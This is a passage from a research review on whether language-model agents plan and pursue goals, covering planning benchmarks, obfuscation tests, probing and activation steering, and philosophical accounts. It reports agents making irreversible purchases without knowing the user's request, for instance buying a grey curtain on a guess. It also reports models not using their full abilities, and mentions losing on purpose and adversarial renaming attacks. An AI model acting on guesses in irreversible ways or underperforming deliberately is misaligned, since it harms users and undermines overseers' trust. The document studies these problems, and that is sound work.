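Corrêa and colleagues tested the claim again on much harder problems. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the answers. The largest Blocksworld tasks had 477 blocks. Each model got one attempt at each task, without tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. A validation program checked every plan. They compared the models with three classical planners, which had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per task.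 Two of the planners, Scorpion Maidu and DecStar, had won tracks of the 2023 competition, and the third, LAMA, is a common baseline.

The researchers then replaced every name with a random string and ran the models again. The numbers of tasks solved, out of 360, were:

| System | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
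| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan, at least for fully specified problems. The improvement came within four months, between OpenAI's release of GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Corrêa and colleagues think it probably came from training GPT-5 on problems that require reasoning. Some of the models' plans had hundreds of steps, and GPT-5 produced one with 1,729 steps for an elevator carrying passengers. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) already treats it as established that the best models have caught up with LAMA.

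Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Scorpion Maidu is only 11 tasks, and it depends heavily on the choice of domains:

| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
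| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |

The model did best in domains with repetitive solutions, such as Childsnack (making sandwiches for children, some with allergies) and Spanner (collecting spanners to tighten nuts). In Rovers, which involves coordinating several vehicles on another planet, it solved only about half as many tasks as the planner. In Blocksworld it often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This well-known method produces the shortest plan for the Sussman anomaly, but it wastes moves when part of a stack is already correct. The test accepted any valid plan, but classical planners remain clearly better at finding the shortest one.

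The three planners also need far fewer computing resources. They used a single processor core and often finished in seconds. DeepSeek-R1 needs over 1,000 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, and language models in general used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. There is little reason to use a language model for a problem already written in PDDL.

### What obfuscation can show

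A model that scores lower after renaming was using the names, but it wasn't necessarily retrieving its plans, because names can help a reasoner too. A person who reads "unlock" can remember what the operator does, but would have to keep looking up "xk7q". Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words), so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of space.

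Performance can also fall gradually as more terms are renamed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the predicates in Blocksworld, the terms for facts such as one block being on another. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with no renaming to 40.0 per cent with every predicate renamed. The model always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were badly formed or had preconditions that did not hold. A system that loses track of what the symbols mean makes these mistakes, and it could do so whether it was retrieving a plan or searching for one.

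Success on disguised tasks does not prove reasoning from scratch either, because random strings hide the names but leave the structure, which a model can recognise. In its written reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight domains, for instance by noticing that a grid with things to push must be Sokoban. If recognition explained its success, its score should have held up better in those four domains. But it solved seven fewer disguised tasks in each group, going from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others. This is good evidence against simple recall, though a model might draw on a familiar structure without naming it. Small differences between the columns mean little, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, solved 39 Blocksworld tasks in disguise and 35 without it.

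Misleading names do more damage than meaningless ones. Obadinma and Zhu trained a small language model to invent names that make other models fail. They rewarded it for making the target model's plan fail and for choosing names far in meaning from the originals. The resulting names cut success by over 70 per cent, even for some planning methods designed to be robust. The target models showed some understanding of the disguised domains but reasoned badly about them. A classical planner would be immune to this attack, which matters if a robot reads labels that an opponent could change. But the attack is a one-sided test of whether models can plan, because the training searched for the names that made them perform worst.

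Some researchers still hold a version of the old view. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) accept that models have nearly caught up with classical planners on familiar domains. They attribute this to knowledge of the world because, they say, performance collapses under obfuscation. "Collapse" describes GPT-4.1's results well, but not a fall from 245 to 231.

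One experiment reversed the planning task by showing a model some of an agent's actions and asking which of several goals the agent was pursuing. GPT-4o's top choices included the true goal about 45 per cent of the time, whether it saw a tenth of the actions or all of them, which suggests that it was guessing from what such agents usually want. Over the same range, GPT-5.4 improved from 47 to 79 per cent, and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B from 67 to 97. Reliance on background knowledge therefore seems to be a weakness of particular models rather than of language models in general.

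### Leaving the search to a planner

Translation into PDDL helps most when the model would otherwise plan badly. La Malfa and colleagues gave models PlanBench problems in ordinary language, with 50 problems of each kind and three runs. These were the percentages solved:

| Problems | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with translation and a planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 |
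| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 |
| Disguised logistics | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 |

Gemini 3 Flash gained nothing from the planner because it already solved nearly everything. GPT-5.4's scores without the planner are suspiciously low, given that the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6 per cent on the same benchmark. The test may have allowed GPT-5.4 little reasoning before it answered. Another language model graded the answers, and GPT-5.4's score for the same answers varied by up to 10 percentage points between gradings.

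The advantage of translation can be very large on bigger problems. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three models on Blocksworld problems with 5 to 100 blocks. When the models planned directly, none solved more than 20 per cent of the problems with 30 blocks. When Gemini 3 Flash instead translated the problems into PDDL, it scored 100 per cent on problems of up to 100 blocks. But the classical planner ran out of time on the larger problems, so the researchers counted a translation as a success if it matched the correct PDDL file. At that size, the experiment therefore measured only whether the model could state the problem correctly.

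The direct-planning result also conflicts with other tests. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints* that Gemini 3 Flash was the only model whose performance did not drop sharply on problems with 50 blocks. Scores evidently depend a good deal on the prompt and on how the model is run, so a single low score is weak evidence that a model cannot do the task.

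Translation itself becomes difficult when a short request describes a huge problem. One sentence can describe 10,000 blocks with all the even-numbered ones in a single stack, but the PDDL version runs to tens of thousands of lines. Jiang and colleagues had models write a short program that generates those lines. With this method, the best models handled every problem size in the main test.

A designer could also send easy problems to a model and hard ones to a planner. Debnath and colleagues found that an estimate based on relaxed problems, which have no delete lists, predicts the length of the shortest plan well, with an average rank correlation of 0.93. But it cannot predict whether a language model will succeed, because changing the names in a problem affects the model's success rate without affecting the estimate.

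### Two abilities that improve separately

Writing a plan draws on several skills. A benchmark called ACPBench-Hard tests eight of them separately, with 130 questions each. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, analysed models' answers with a method from educational testing, which estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the pattern of right and wrong answers. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from assuming two abilities:

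P(correct) = σ(ability₁ − difficulty₁) × σ(ability₂ − difficulty₂)

The function σ converts any number into a probability. The two probabilities are multiplied, so strength in one ability cannot make up for weakness in the other. A model with a 90 per cent chance of getting the first part right and a 10 per cent chance of getting the second right answers correctly only 9 per cent of the time.

The first ability is judging whether an action is possible now and what it would change. For example, the robot can't unlock Room 12 while it is at the drawer. The second is working out what any series of actions could achieve and what every successful plan must include. In the parcel problem, no series of the available actions could put the parcel in the drawer, and the robot must get the key at some point in every successful plan. Larger models and longer written reasoning improved the first ability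 but hardly affected the second. Models were right only 3 per cent of the time when they had to write their own answers about which actions could ever become possible. They scored over 60 percentage points higher on multiple-choice versions.

The model Qwen3.5-27B scored 57 per cent on questions about which facts could ever become true. Its score rose to 70 per cent when the researchers gave it a full list of what was reachable. It fell to 35 per cent when they asked the model to write a program to produce the list, mostly because its programs described the problem wrongly or searched it badly.

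All the models in this study had 27 billion parameters or fewer, and the pattern may not hold for the largest models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's long valid plans do not show whether it does, because a model can find one way to reach a goal without working out what else it could reach.

### New rules, real cities and robots

Huang, Mohan and colleagues made familiar problems unfamiliar by adding one sentence to each. In one problem, a red block sits on a blue one, a yellow block stands beside them, and the task is to reverse the red and blue blocks. The added sentence might require that whoever moves the red block must move the yellow one immediately afterwards. This resembles changing the rooks' tubes more than renaming does, because a remembered solution no longer works. Such sentences often halved performance, and even the strongest model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, dropped by around 30 per cent. Added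 constraints also cut the success of translation by two thirds or more on disguised Blocksworld problems. These drops need not be due to memory, because some constraints make a problem take longer to solve or make it impossible, so the new versions may just be harder.

Outside formal problems, a planner also has to find out the facts. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in a ReAct loop with tools for searching places, routes, weather and opening times in six real cities. In one kind of task, the models had to produce plans, such as one for a three-day trip to Shanghai with fixed arrival and hotel times, public transport and a daily budget. They completed 3.4 per cent of these tasks on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for the best score, 8.7 per cent.

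The same Gemini 3.1 Pro had beaten the competition-winning planners, so an inability to order steps is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Across all tasks in fixed conditions, the researchers traced over 80 per cent of failures to finding, checking and combining evidence. The most common fault was making claims about places that were unsupported by anything the model had looked up.

When conditions changed during a task, average success fell from 19.1 to 5.7 per cent. The models made most of their enquiries in the first third of the available time and often never checked again, much like a bold agent in a fast-changing Tileworld. Even in runs where a model had seen every relevant change, it reached a correct decision only 43 per cent of the time. In 36 per cent of these runs, it reported the changes correctly but still decided wrongly.

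A separate planning step does not always help a model that can already act. In *Embo-Harness* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than any in the studies above, controlled a robot arm on 20 tasks, three times each. In one version, an extra call to the model first divided the task into subtasks. The robot then succeeded in 61.7 per cent of its attempts, against 65.0 per cent without the extra call, and took 16.5 minutes instead of 13.9. The difference in success is two attempts out of 60, so the experiment shows no gain from the extra step and no real harm beyond the delay. Without the extra call, the model may have been planning as it went along. Giving it sharper camera images raised its success rate from 65.0 to 83.3 per cent.

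## Experiments on whether goals and plans drive actions

Benchmark scores do not show why a model took each step. As in the experiments on rats, if an agent infers its action from a goal and a belief about means, changing either should change the action. For example, a parcel robot should stop looking for the key to Room 12 if its delivery is moved to Room 14, but not if the corridor is repainted.

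Researchers can intervene on a language model by changing the text it reads or by changing its activations, the numbers the network computes between that text and the output.

### Taking the task away

The crudest way to change a goal is to delete it. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, did this in three simulations that run in text: household chores in ALFWorld, science experiments in ScienceWorld and online shopping in WebShop. From recorded runs they took 400 moments at which an agent had to choose its next action, and replaced the description of the task with "xxxx". The model could still read the earlier actions and their results, and it could reply with either an action or a question to the user. These are the percentages of responses in which each model simply acted:

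| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 81.3 | 36.7 | 94.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8 | 41.9 | 96.0 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91.5 | 91.8 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 98.5 | 91.6 | 92.1 |

In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, acted in 99.7 per cent of its responses when the record suggested a definite next step, for instance when the agent had picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe. When it still had to choose an object or a destination, it acted in 28.9 per cent and otherwise asked what the task was. In ScienceWorld, the figures were 60.2 and 1.8 per cent.

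These results do not show that the model ignores goals. An agent that knew the task took the earlier actions, so the record of those actions is evidence of the task. A person who took over from a colleague standing at a safe with a phone in hand would probably open the safe too, and a wrong guess would do little harm.

The models' actions are harder to justify in the shopping tasks, where a product page with every option already selected suggests a purchase but does not show that the product is the right one. GPT-5.6-Sol acted in all 500 of its responses to such pages. In one case, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that nobody had stated a goal, inferred that the user must have wanted grey because the last step had selected grey, and bought a grey curtain. The inference has some basis, but a purchase is hard to undo, and a single question would have established what the user wanted. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash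 stated in 920 of its 960 shopping actions that it lacked the requirements. Another model classified all 920 as depending on the missing details.

In another experiment, the agents had a damaged task description from the start, so they had no earlier actions to guess from. One ScienceWorld task had told the agent to use a red box for results above 150 °C and a green box for results below. The damaged version mentioned only "the box" in both cases. An agent that asked about the missing rule would have received the full task, but GPT-5.6-Sol's success in ScienceWorld still fell from 84.0 to 52.0 per cent. In 62 cases it succeeded with the full description and failed with the damaged one, and in 59 of those it never asked. This is better evidence of a fault than the "xxxx" test, because the agent needed the information and could have got it by asking, but went ahead without it.

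### Replacing the task

Liu and colleagues also changed the task while leaving the page the same. For example, where the recorded agent had selected blue, they told the model that the user wanted red. A model that still selects blue is following the context rather than the task. The researchers ran 458 such tests on seven open models, before and during training on recorded runs from the same simulations.

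Training made the models more likely to repeat the old action in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulation. In ALFWorld, the rate rose from 6.0 to 55.0 per cent for Ministral-8B and from 0.6 to 14.3 per cent for Qwen3-8B. Part of the rise may have occurred only because untrained models seldom produced the recorded action for any task. But Ministral-8B reached 14.0 per cent after 20 of the 800 training steps, so most of its rise came later. The pattern resembles the behaviour of Adams's rats, which stopped responding to the value of the food after long training. The task still affected what the trained models did, though, since they repeated the old action less than half the time in all but one combination.

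Liu and colleagues suggest that the cause is this kind of training, which rewards a model for predicting what the recorded agent did next. A model can predict a purchase by checking the product against the request, or by learning that purchases follow once an agent has selected all the options. Both ways fit the recordings equally well, so nothing forces the model to learn to check the product.

During training, the models' attention to the task description decreased and their attention to the current observation increased. Attention measures how heavily a network draws on each earlier piece of text. It is weak evidence by itself, because later pieces of text may already carry information about the task. Training the model on examples that began by restating the task did not solve the problem either. After this training, Qwen3-8B correctly wrote that two phones belonged in the safe, then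 put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

The proposed remedy makes the recorded response depend on the task. For each training example, the researchers measure the model's loss, which is higher the less expected the response is, under the right task and under a similar but wrong one:

ρ = loss given the wrong task ÷ loss given the right task

If the model uses the task, the response should be less expected under the wrong one, so ρ should be high. Training then adds a penalty whenever ρ falls below its starting value:

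penalty = 0.3 × max(0, log ρ at the start − log ρ now)

On kinds of task absent from training, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average success from 42.5 to 47.6 per cent and Llama-3.1-8B's from 36.8 to 40.1 per cent. It also made Qwen3-8B less likely to repeat an old action after the task had changed. The wrong task has to closely resemble the correct one. Randomly chosen tasks gave about the same success as ordinary training, possibly because the recorded response was already so unlikely under an unrelated task that the model had little left to learn.

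### Changing what the agent believes

An experimenter can also keep the goal and change the facts. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the open model GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid with walls to a goal square, with the whole grid written out in its prompt. In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the agent had to collect a key first, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door and left the key where it was.

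The agent still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs. Arghal and colleagues stress this bias, and suggest that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. But the drop from 100 to 17 per cent is good evidence that the agent usually fetched the key because of the door, since a pure habit of collecting keys would have left the rate at 100. When the agent strayed from a shortest route, 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key.

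In another grid, one of two equally short routes contained a useless key. The agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, which need not be a mistake, since that route was as good as the other. Reflecting or rotating the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, should not affect how well the agent does, and none of these changes made a significant difference.

Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, isolated the one piece of information that should decide a choice. GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen3-Max picked one of six responses, such as option A, option B, veto or defer. Both always chose correctly when given either the full record of an event or only the decisive item. Without that item, their accuracy was at most 20.8 per cent. When the prompt contained the decisive item from a different event, GPT-5.4-mini followed it in 95.8 per cent of cases and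 Qwen3-Max in 53.3 per cent.

The decisive item clearly controlled these choices. But it contained the code of the correct response, so a model could succeed by copying the code, without inferring a means from an end. A test of means-end inference would have to state the goal and the relevant fact separately, as the grid with the door does, so that the model has to combine them.

The measure still had some practical value. Jia scored how closely six models' choices followed the decisive information in 300 bug reports, and used the scores to predict whether a model would find the file that needed changing. Adding these scores to the other predictors raised the probability of ranking a random success above a random failure from 87.3 to 93.5 per cent.

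### Unused abilities

An agent may respond correctly to its goal and still make little effort to achieve it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities for a given goal. They measure it as follows:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (best result its abilities allow − random result)

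In one task, a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of up to five toy blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contains some random error. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers use its errors on that test to simulate the towers it would build if it always measured that carefully. Suppose towers average 15 cm with random choices, 17.5 cm in the simulation, and 16.5 cm when the model builds them. The model has then gained 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2.5 cm, so its score is 0.6. A score of 1 means the model did as well as its measuring ability allows, even if that ability is poor.

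Most of the models tested, which date from 2025 or earlier, scored below 1 on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not eliminate the shortfall. The scores are weak evidence about current models, but the method still applies to them.

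Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained a model to keep its answers short or to finish promptly. Such a model could score low because it is trading the height of the tower against another goal. A high score does not rule out that the agent is a lookup table. The measure is most useful for distinguishing an agent that cannot do something from one that can but does not.

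### Reading activations and changing them

To find out whether a model has a plan before it acts, researchers run it on many inputs and record its activations at one point in the network. They then train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict something from those activations, such as the model's move after next. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations contain that information or something closely correlated with it.

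A probe may find information that the model does not use. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that counts up in twos from 0. A probe could probably predict many of its later numbers, but the task requires no planning. The network can also copy information to a point where no later step uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) raises this possibility for rhymes, and adds that a flexible probe can score well by memorising its training examples.

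An intervention tests whether the model uses the information. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. In activation steering, they add a vector that shifts the activations in a chosen direction. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, calculate a vector for changing one rhyme into another from many example lines:

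steering vector = average activation for lines ending in "-ight" − average activation for lines ending in "-ing"

They then add 1.5 times this vector at a single point in the text and let the model continue. If the next line ends in "light" instead of "sing", something at that point affected the rhyme.

Interventions can also give misleading results. A change at one point may have no effect because the network holds the same information elsewhere. A large change may alter the output only because it damages the network, so careful studies include controls. As controls, Ma and Rui replaced activations with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence, and the models almost never produced the rhyme under test.

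### Look-ahead in chess and Sokoban

Some of the clearest internal evidence comes from networks that play games. The chess engine Leela Chess Zero uses a neural network to propose moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether this network itself looks ahead to later moves or relies on rules of thumb. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92 per cent accuracy. Activations on the squares of future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Parts of the network carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves, as expected if later moves helped determine earlier ones.

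The researchers had selected positions that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results show that the network can look ahead but not how often it does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that this behavior varies greatly with the position. Look-ahead also does not always decide the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose solutions the network "forgets", and attributes the failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead, so a prediction based only on the look-ahead would be wrong in these cases.

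In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, and traces the routes it plans for the boxes and for itself. During play, the researchers added walls that blocked an obvious route in some levels and removed walls to open a better route in others. The network's internal plans adapted in both cases. This applies the change-of-belief test to the plan instead of the move. Changing the goal, the other half of the test, is harder with a chess or Sokoban network because training has fixed its goal and researchers can't give it a new one in words.

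### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one token at a time, so it might choose each word without planning what comes later. Rhyming couplets are a good test of this because the second line has to end in a rhyme, and a writer who has already chosen the rhyming word can lead up to it.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model began its answer, its activations already represented "rabbit" and "habit" as possible endings. When the researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted the representation of an unrelated word, such as "green", the model ended its line with that word.

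The words before the rhyme also changed. "Like a starving" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit", so the planned ending seems to have affected the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen distinguish forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write suitable words before it. Only backward planning resembles reasoning from an end to a means. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may immediately represent "Austin" and write it two words later, but it would have written "is" first even without representing "Austin".

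Results from smaller models appear to conflict. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave the carrot line to Google's Gemma-2-2B, which replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Representations of "habit" affected the output only at the very end of the line, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised. The model did sometimes plan when it wrote code. In one task it had to form the largest possible number from some digits, and it began a line with "digits" in order to sort them. When the researchers suppressed "sort" in advance, it wrote a different program that never sorted the digits and failed the tests.

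Maar and colleagues steered 23 open models and found implicit planning in all of them, including models with only one billion parameters. For example, steering Gemma2 9B towards the rhyme "-ight" changed the line "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In question answering, steering towards a different noun also changed whether the models wrote "a" or "an" before it.

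Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in Alibaba's Qwen-3 models. Given the prompt "Someone who handles financial records is", only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an", as in "an accountant", over "a". Suppressing its representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. When writing couplets, the larger models often selected a rhyme in advance, but showed little sign of choosing the preceding words to fit it.

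Ma and Rui tested models with up to 70 billion parameters from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. They then copied in the activations from a line with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, doing this at the line break produced the other rhyme up to 63 per cent of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B it had almost no effect, even though a probe could read the rhyme there. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line throughout.

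### Whether the definitions explain the conflict

Much of the conflict comes from what each study counts as planning:

| Study | What it requires | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | Suppressing one planned word early removes it and changes the next word and others in between | Gemma-2-2B improvises the couplet |
| Maar and colleagues | Steering at the end of the first line changes the rhyme, and the second line leads up to it | All 23 models plan |
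| Hanna and Ameisen | The planned word or rhyme causes both itself and a context that suits it | Simple planning at 14 billion parameters, little in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | Changing the activations at the line break changes the rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B plans there |

The place of the intervention matters most. All 23 models responded when Maar and colleagues steered at the last word of the first line. But the second line has to rhyme with that word, so steering there is much like changing the prompt. A model that only looked back for a rhyme at the end of its own line would respond the same way. When they steered at the line break, they found a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Their measurements therefore agree with those of Ma and Rui, and the two groups differ mainly in what they call planning.

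Nainani and colleagues test for a plan to write one particular word, so a model that had planned only to write some word ending in "-abbit" could fail. They also analysed this couplet in detail in one small model, which is little evidence about couplets in general.

Backward planning remains disputed because two of the studies, both on Qwen3 models, reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the models finish them. The models chose the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must have made it more likely. Hanna and Ameisen steered models towards a new rhyme and found that the resulting lines made it no more likely than the original lines did. But they left the first line in place, and the rhyme it supplied could have hidden any effect of the words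 in between. They also steered only the features that a rule of thumb identified as rhymes, and it missed some.

Both results would make sense if models usually plan a few words ahead and seldom plan a whole line. In the larger Qwen-3 models, Hanna and Ameisen occasionally found a representation of "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". The words "in the" already make some rhymes more likely than others, even if nothing earlier in the line does.

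Differences in definition do not explain all the variation in results. Ma and Rui applied the same test to every model and found a large effect in Gemma-3-27B but almost none in models of similar or greater size, including Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twice as large. The models themselves must therefore work differently, and size does not explain the difference.

### A grid agent's map and moves

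Arghal and colleagues studied GPT-OSS-20B as an agent that had to reach a goal in a grid. They trained probes to read its representation of the grid from its activations just before it began to reason. The best probe identified about 70 per cent of the squares correctly. It usually placed the agent and the goal near their true positions but often missed walls.

Researchers can use such a map to check whether a bad move was sensible given what the agent believed. On average, 82.5 per cent of the agent's moves were the best available on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were right on the decoded one. Arghal and colleagues take this to mean that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

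That figure is less impressive than it sounds. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the agent closer to a given square, so a mistaken move has a good chance of being right on a slightly different map. The rate was highest in fairly open grids, at 88.4 per cent, and fell to 37.4 per cent in mazes, where few moves are right by accident. The agent's moves also matched the real grid better than they matched the decoded map, perhaps because that map was less accurate than the information the agent was using.

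A second set of probes looked for the agent's planned moves. The best probe predicted the next move 66.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded after the model had finished reasoning, and 41.5 per cent of the time from activations recorded before reasoning. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Longer plans were much harder to decode. The probe got the first five moves all right in only 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing, and this result came from the activations before reasoning. The map also became harder to decode after reasoning. The model may have replaced a rough view of the whole route with a clearer choice of the next step.

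None of this shows that the decoded map or plan caused the moves. Arghal and colleagues patched in activations from grids in which they had moved the agent or the goal. Patching a single layer at the points in the text where the probes had read the map had no effect on the agent's moves. Patching changed the moves only when it covered every layer at once, and only at the text describing the grid or at the token just before the action. Changing every layer at the grid description is close to giving the model a different grid to read. It confirms that the moves depend on the grid, as the door experiment had already shown, but the role of the decoded map is still unknown.

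## The dispute over whether language models reason from ends to means

People who agree that GPT-OSS-20B usually fetched a key because a locked door blocked its way can still disagree about whether it reasoned from an end to a means. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, conclude that whether current models can reason depends on background assumptions as well as on disputed evidence. Some philosophers require only that goals and beliefs best explain what a system does. Others require internal states that function as goals and beliefs. The most demanding views require the system to take its premises to support its conclusion, or to be answerable for that conclusion.

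### Goals and beliefs as the best explanation

Interpretationists, including Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if its behaviour is complex enough and is best explained by attributing them to it. On this view, its desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are whatever would have to be true for the actions to promote those goals. The system's internal workings are not directly relevant. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* defends this approach as the best available way to explain language models and as a justification for the psychological vocabulary researchers already use about them.

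Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, think coding agents fit this description well. Such an agent breaks a large goal into parts, writes code, runs tests and tries something else when a plan fails. It often writes out a plan and follows it. An interpretationist can naturally say that the agent believes a test has failed, wants to satisfy the user and intends to fix the bug.

They consider instability the most serious difficulty. A slight change in the wording of a request can make a model behave very differently, whereas a system with a goal should pursue it by different means as circumstances change. They suggest two replies. One is that each session with a model is a separate agent, so the session that plays chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry that another session writes. The other is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains all the different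 behaviour, and that inconsistent answers are evidence of lying.

Treating each session as an agent explains why a model's goals differ from one day to the next. But saying that a session wants to win at chess implies something about what it would do under slightly different conditions, such as a reworded request. If rewording the request would have made it lose on purpose, the goal of winning explains less than it seemed to. The goal of "pleasing the user" predicts little until someone specifies what pleases users, because almost anything might please somebody.

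*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024), by Ward and colleagues, formally defines intention in terms of the reasons for which an agent chooses its action, and uses the definition to infer language models' intentions from their behaviour. The definition assumes that the system uses a causal model of its environment in a robustly optimal way. Ward and colleagues concede that it is unclear how far this is true of language models, and the models' instability is one reason to doubt it.

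### How much depends on the observer

If goals are whatever best explains behaviour, they may depend partly on who is explaining it. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. They begin with a definition by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, under which a system is directed towards a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible. A mouse in a maze that always turns towards the cheese scores highly.

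If there is no cheese in a maze, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so a mouse's behaviour cannot show whether it is looking for cheese. Even when there is cheese, the mouse may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or just something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score shows how well a chosen model fits the system, not a property of the system itself. They still accept that such scores can be useful in suitable settings.

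An experimenter can often tell two candidate goals apart. If it is unclear whether the parcel robot aims to deliver the parcel to Room 12 or to the person who works there, moving that person to Room 14 would settle the question. Some finer distinctions will always remain untested, but a ruler marked in millimetres can show that one table is longer than another even though it cannot settle smaller differences. The argument also applies to real mice, as Rajcic and Søgaard recognise, and to people, so it is no reason to treat language models as a special case.

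They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then gave the networks' weights (the numbers adjusted during training) to a classifier, which could not tell which task a network had learned. This result has little bearing on language-model agents, which usually receive their goals in a prompt. Such a goal would show up in the activations, which change with every input, not the weights.

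Their argument that an animal need not represent a goal to reach it is harder to answer. They cite a study in which mice learned to represent their progress through a task. A robot could similarly reach Room 12 by tracking its progress through a routine, without representing the parcel as being in the room.

### Internal states with the right role

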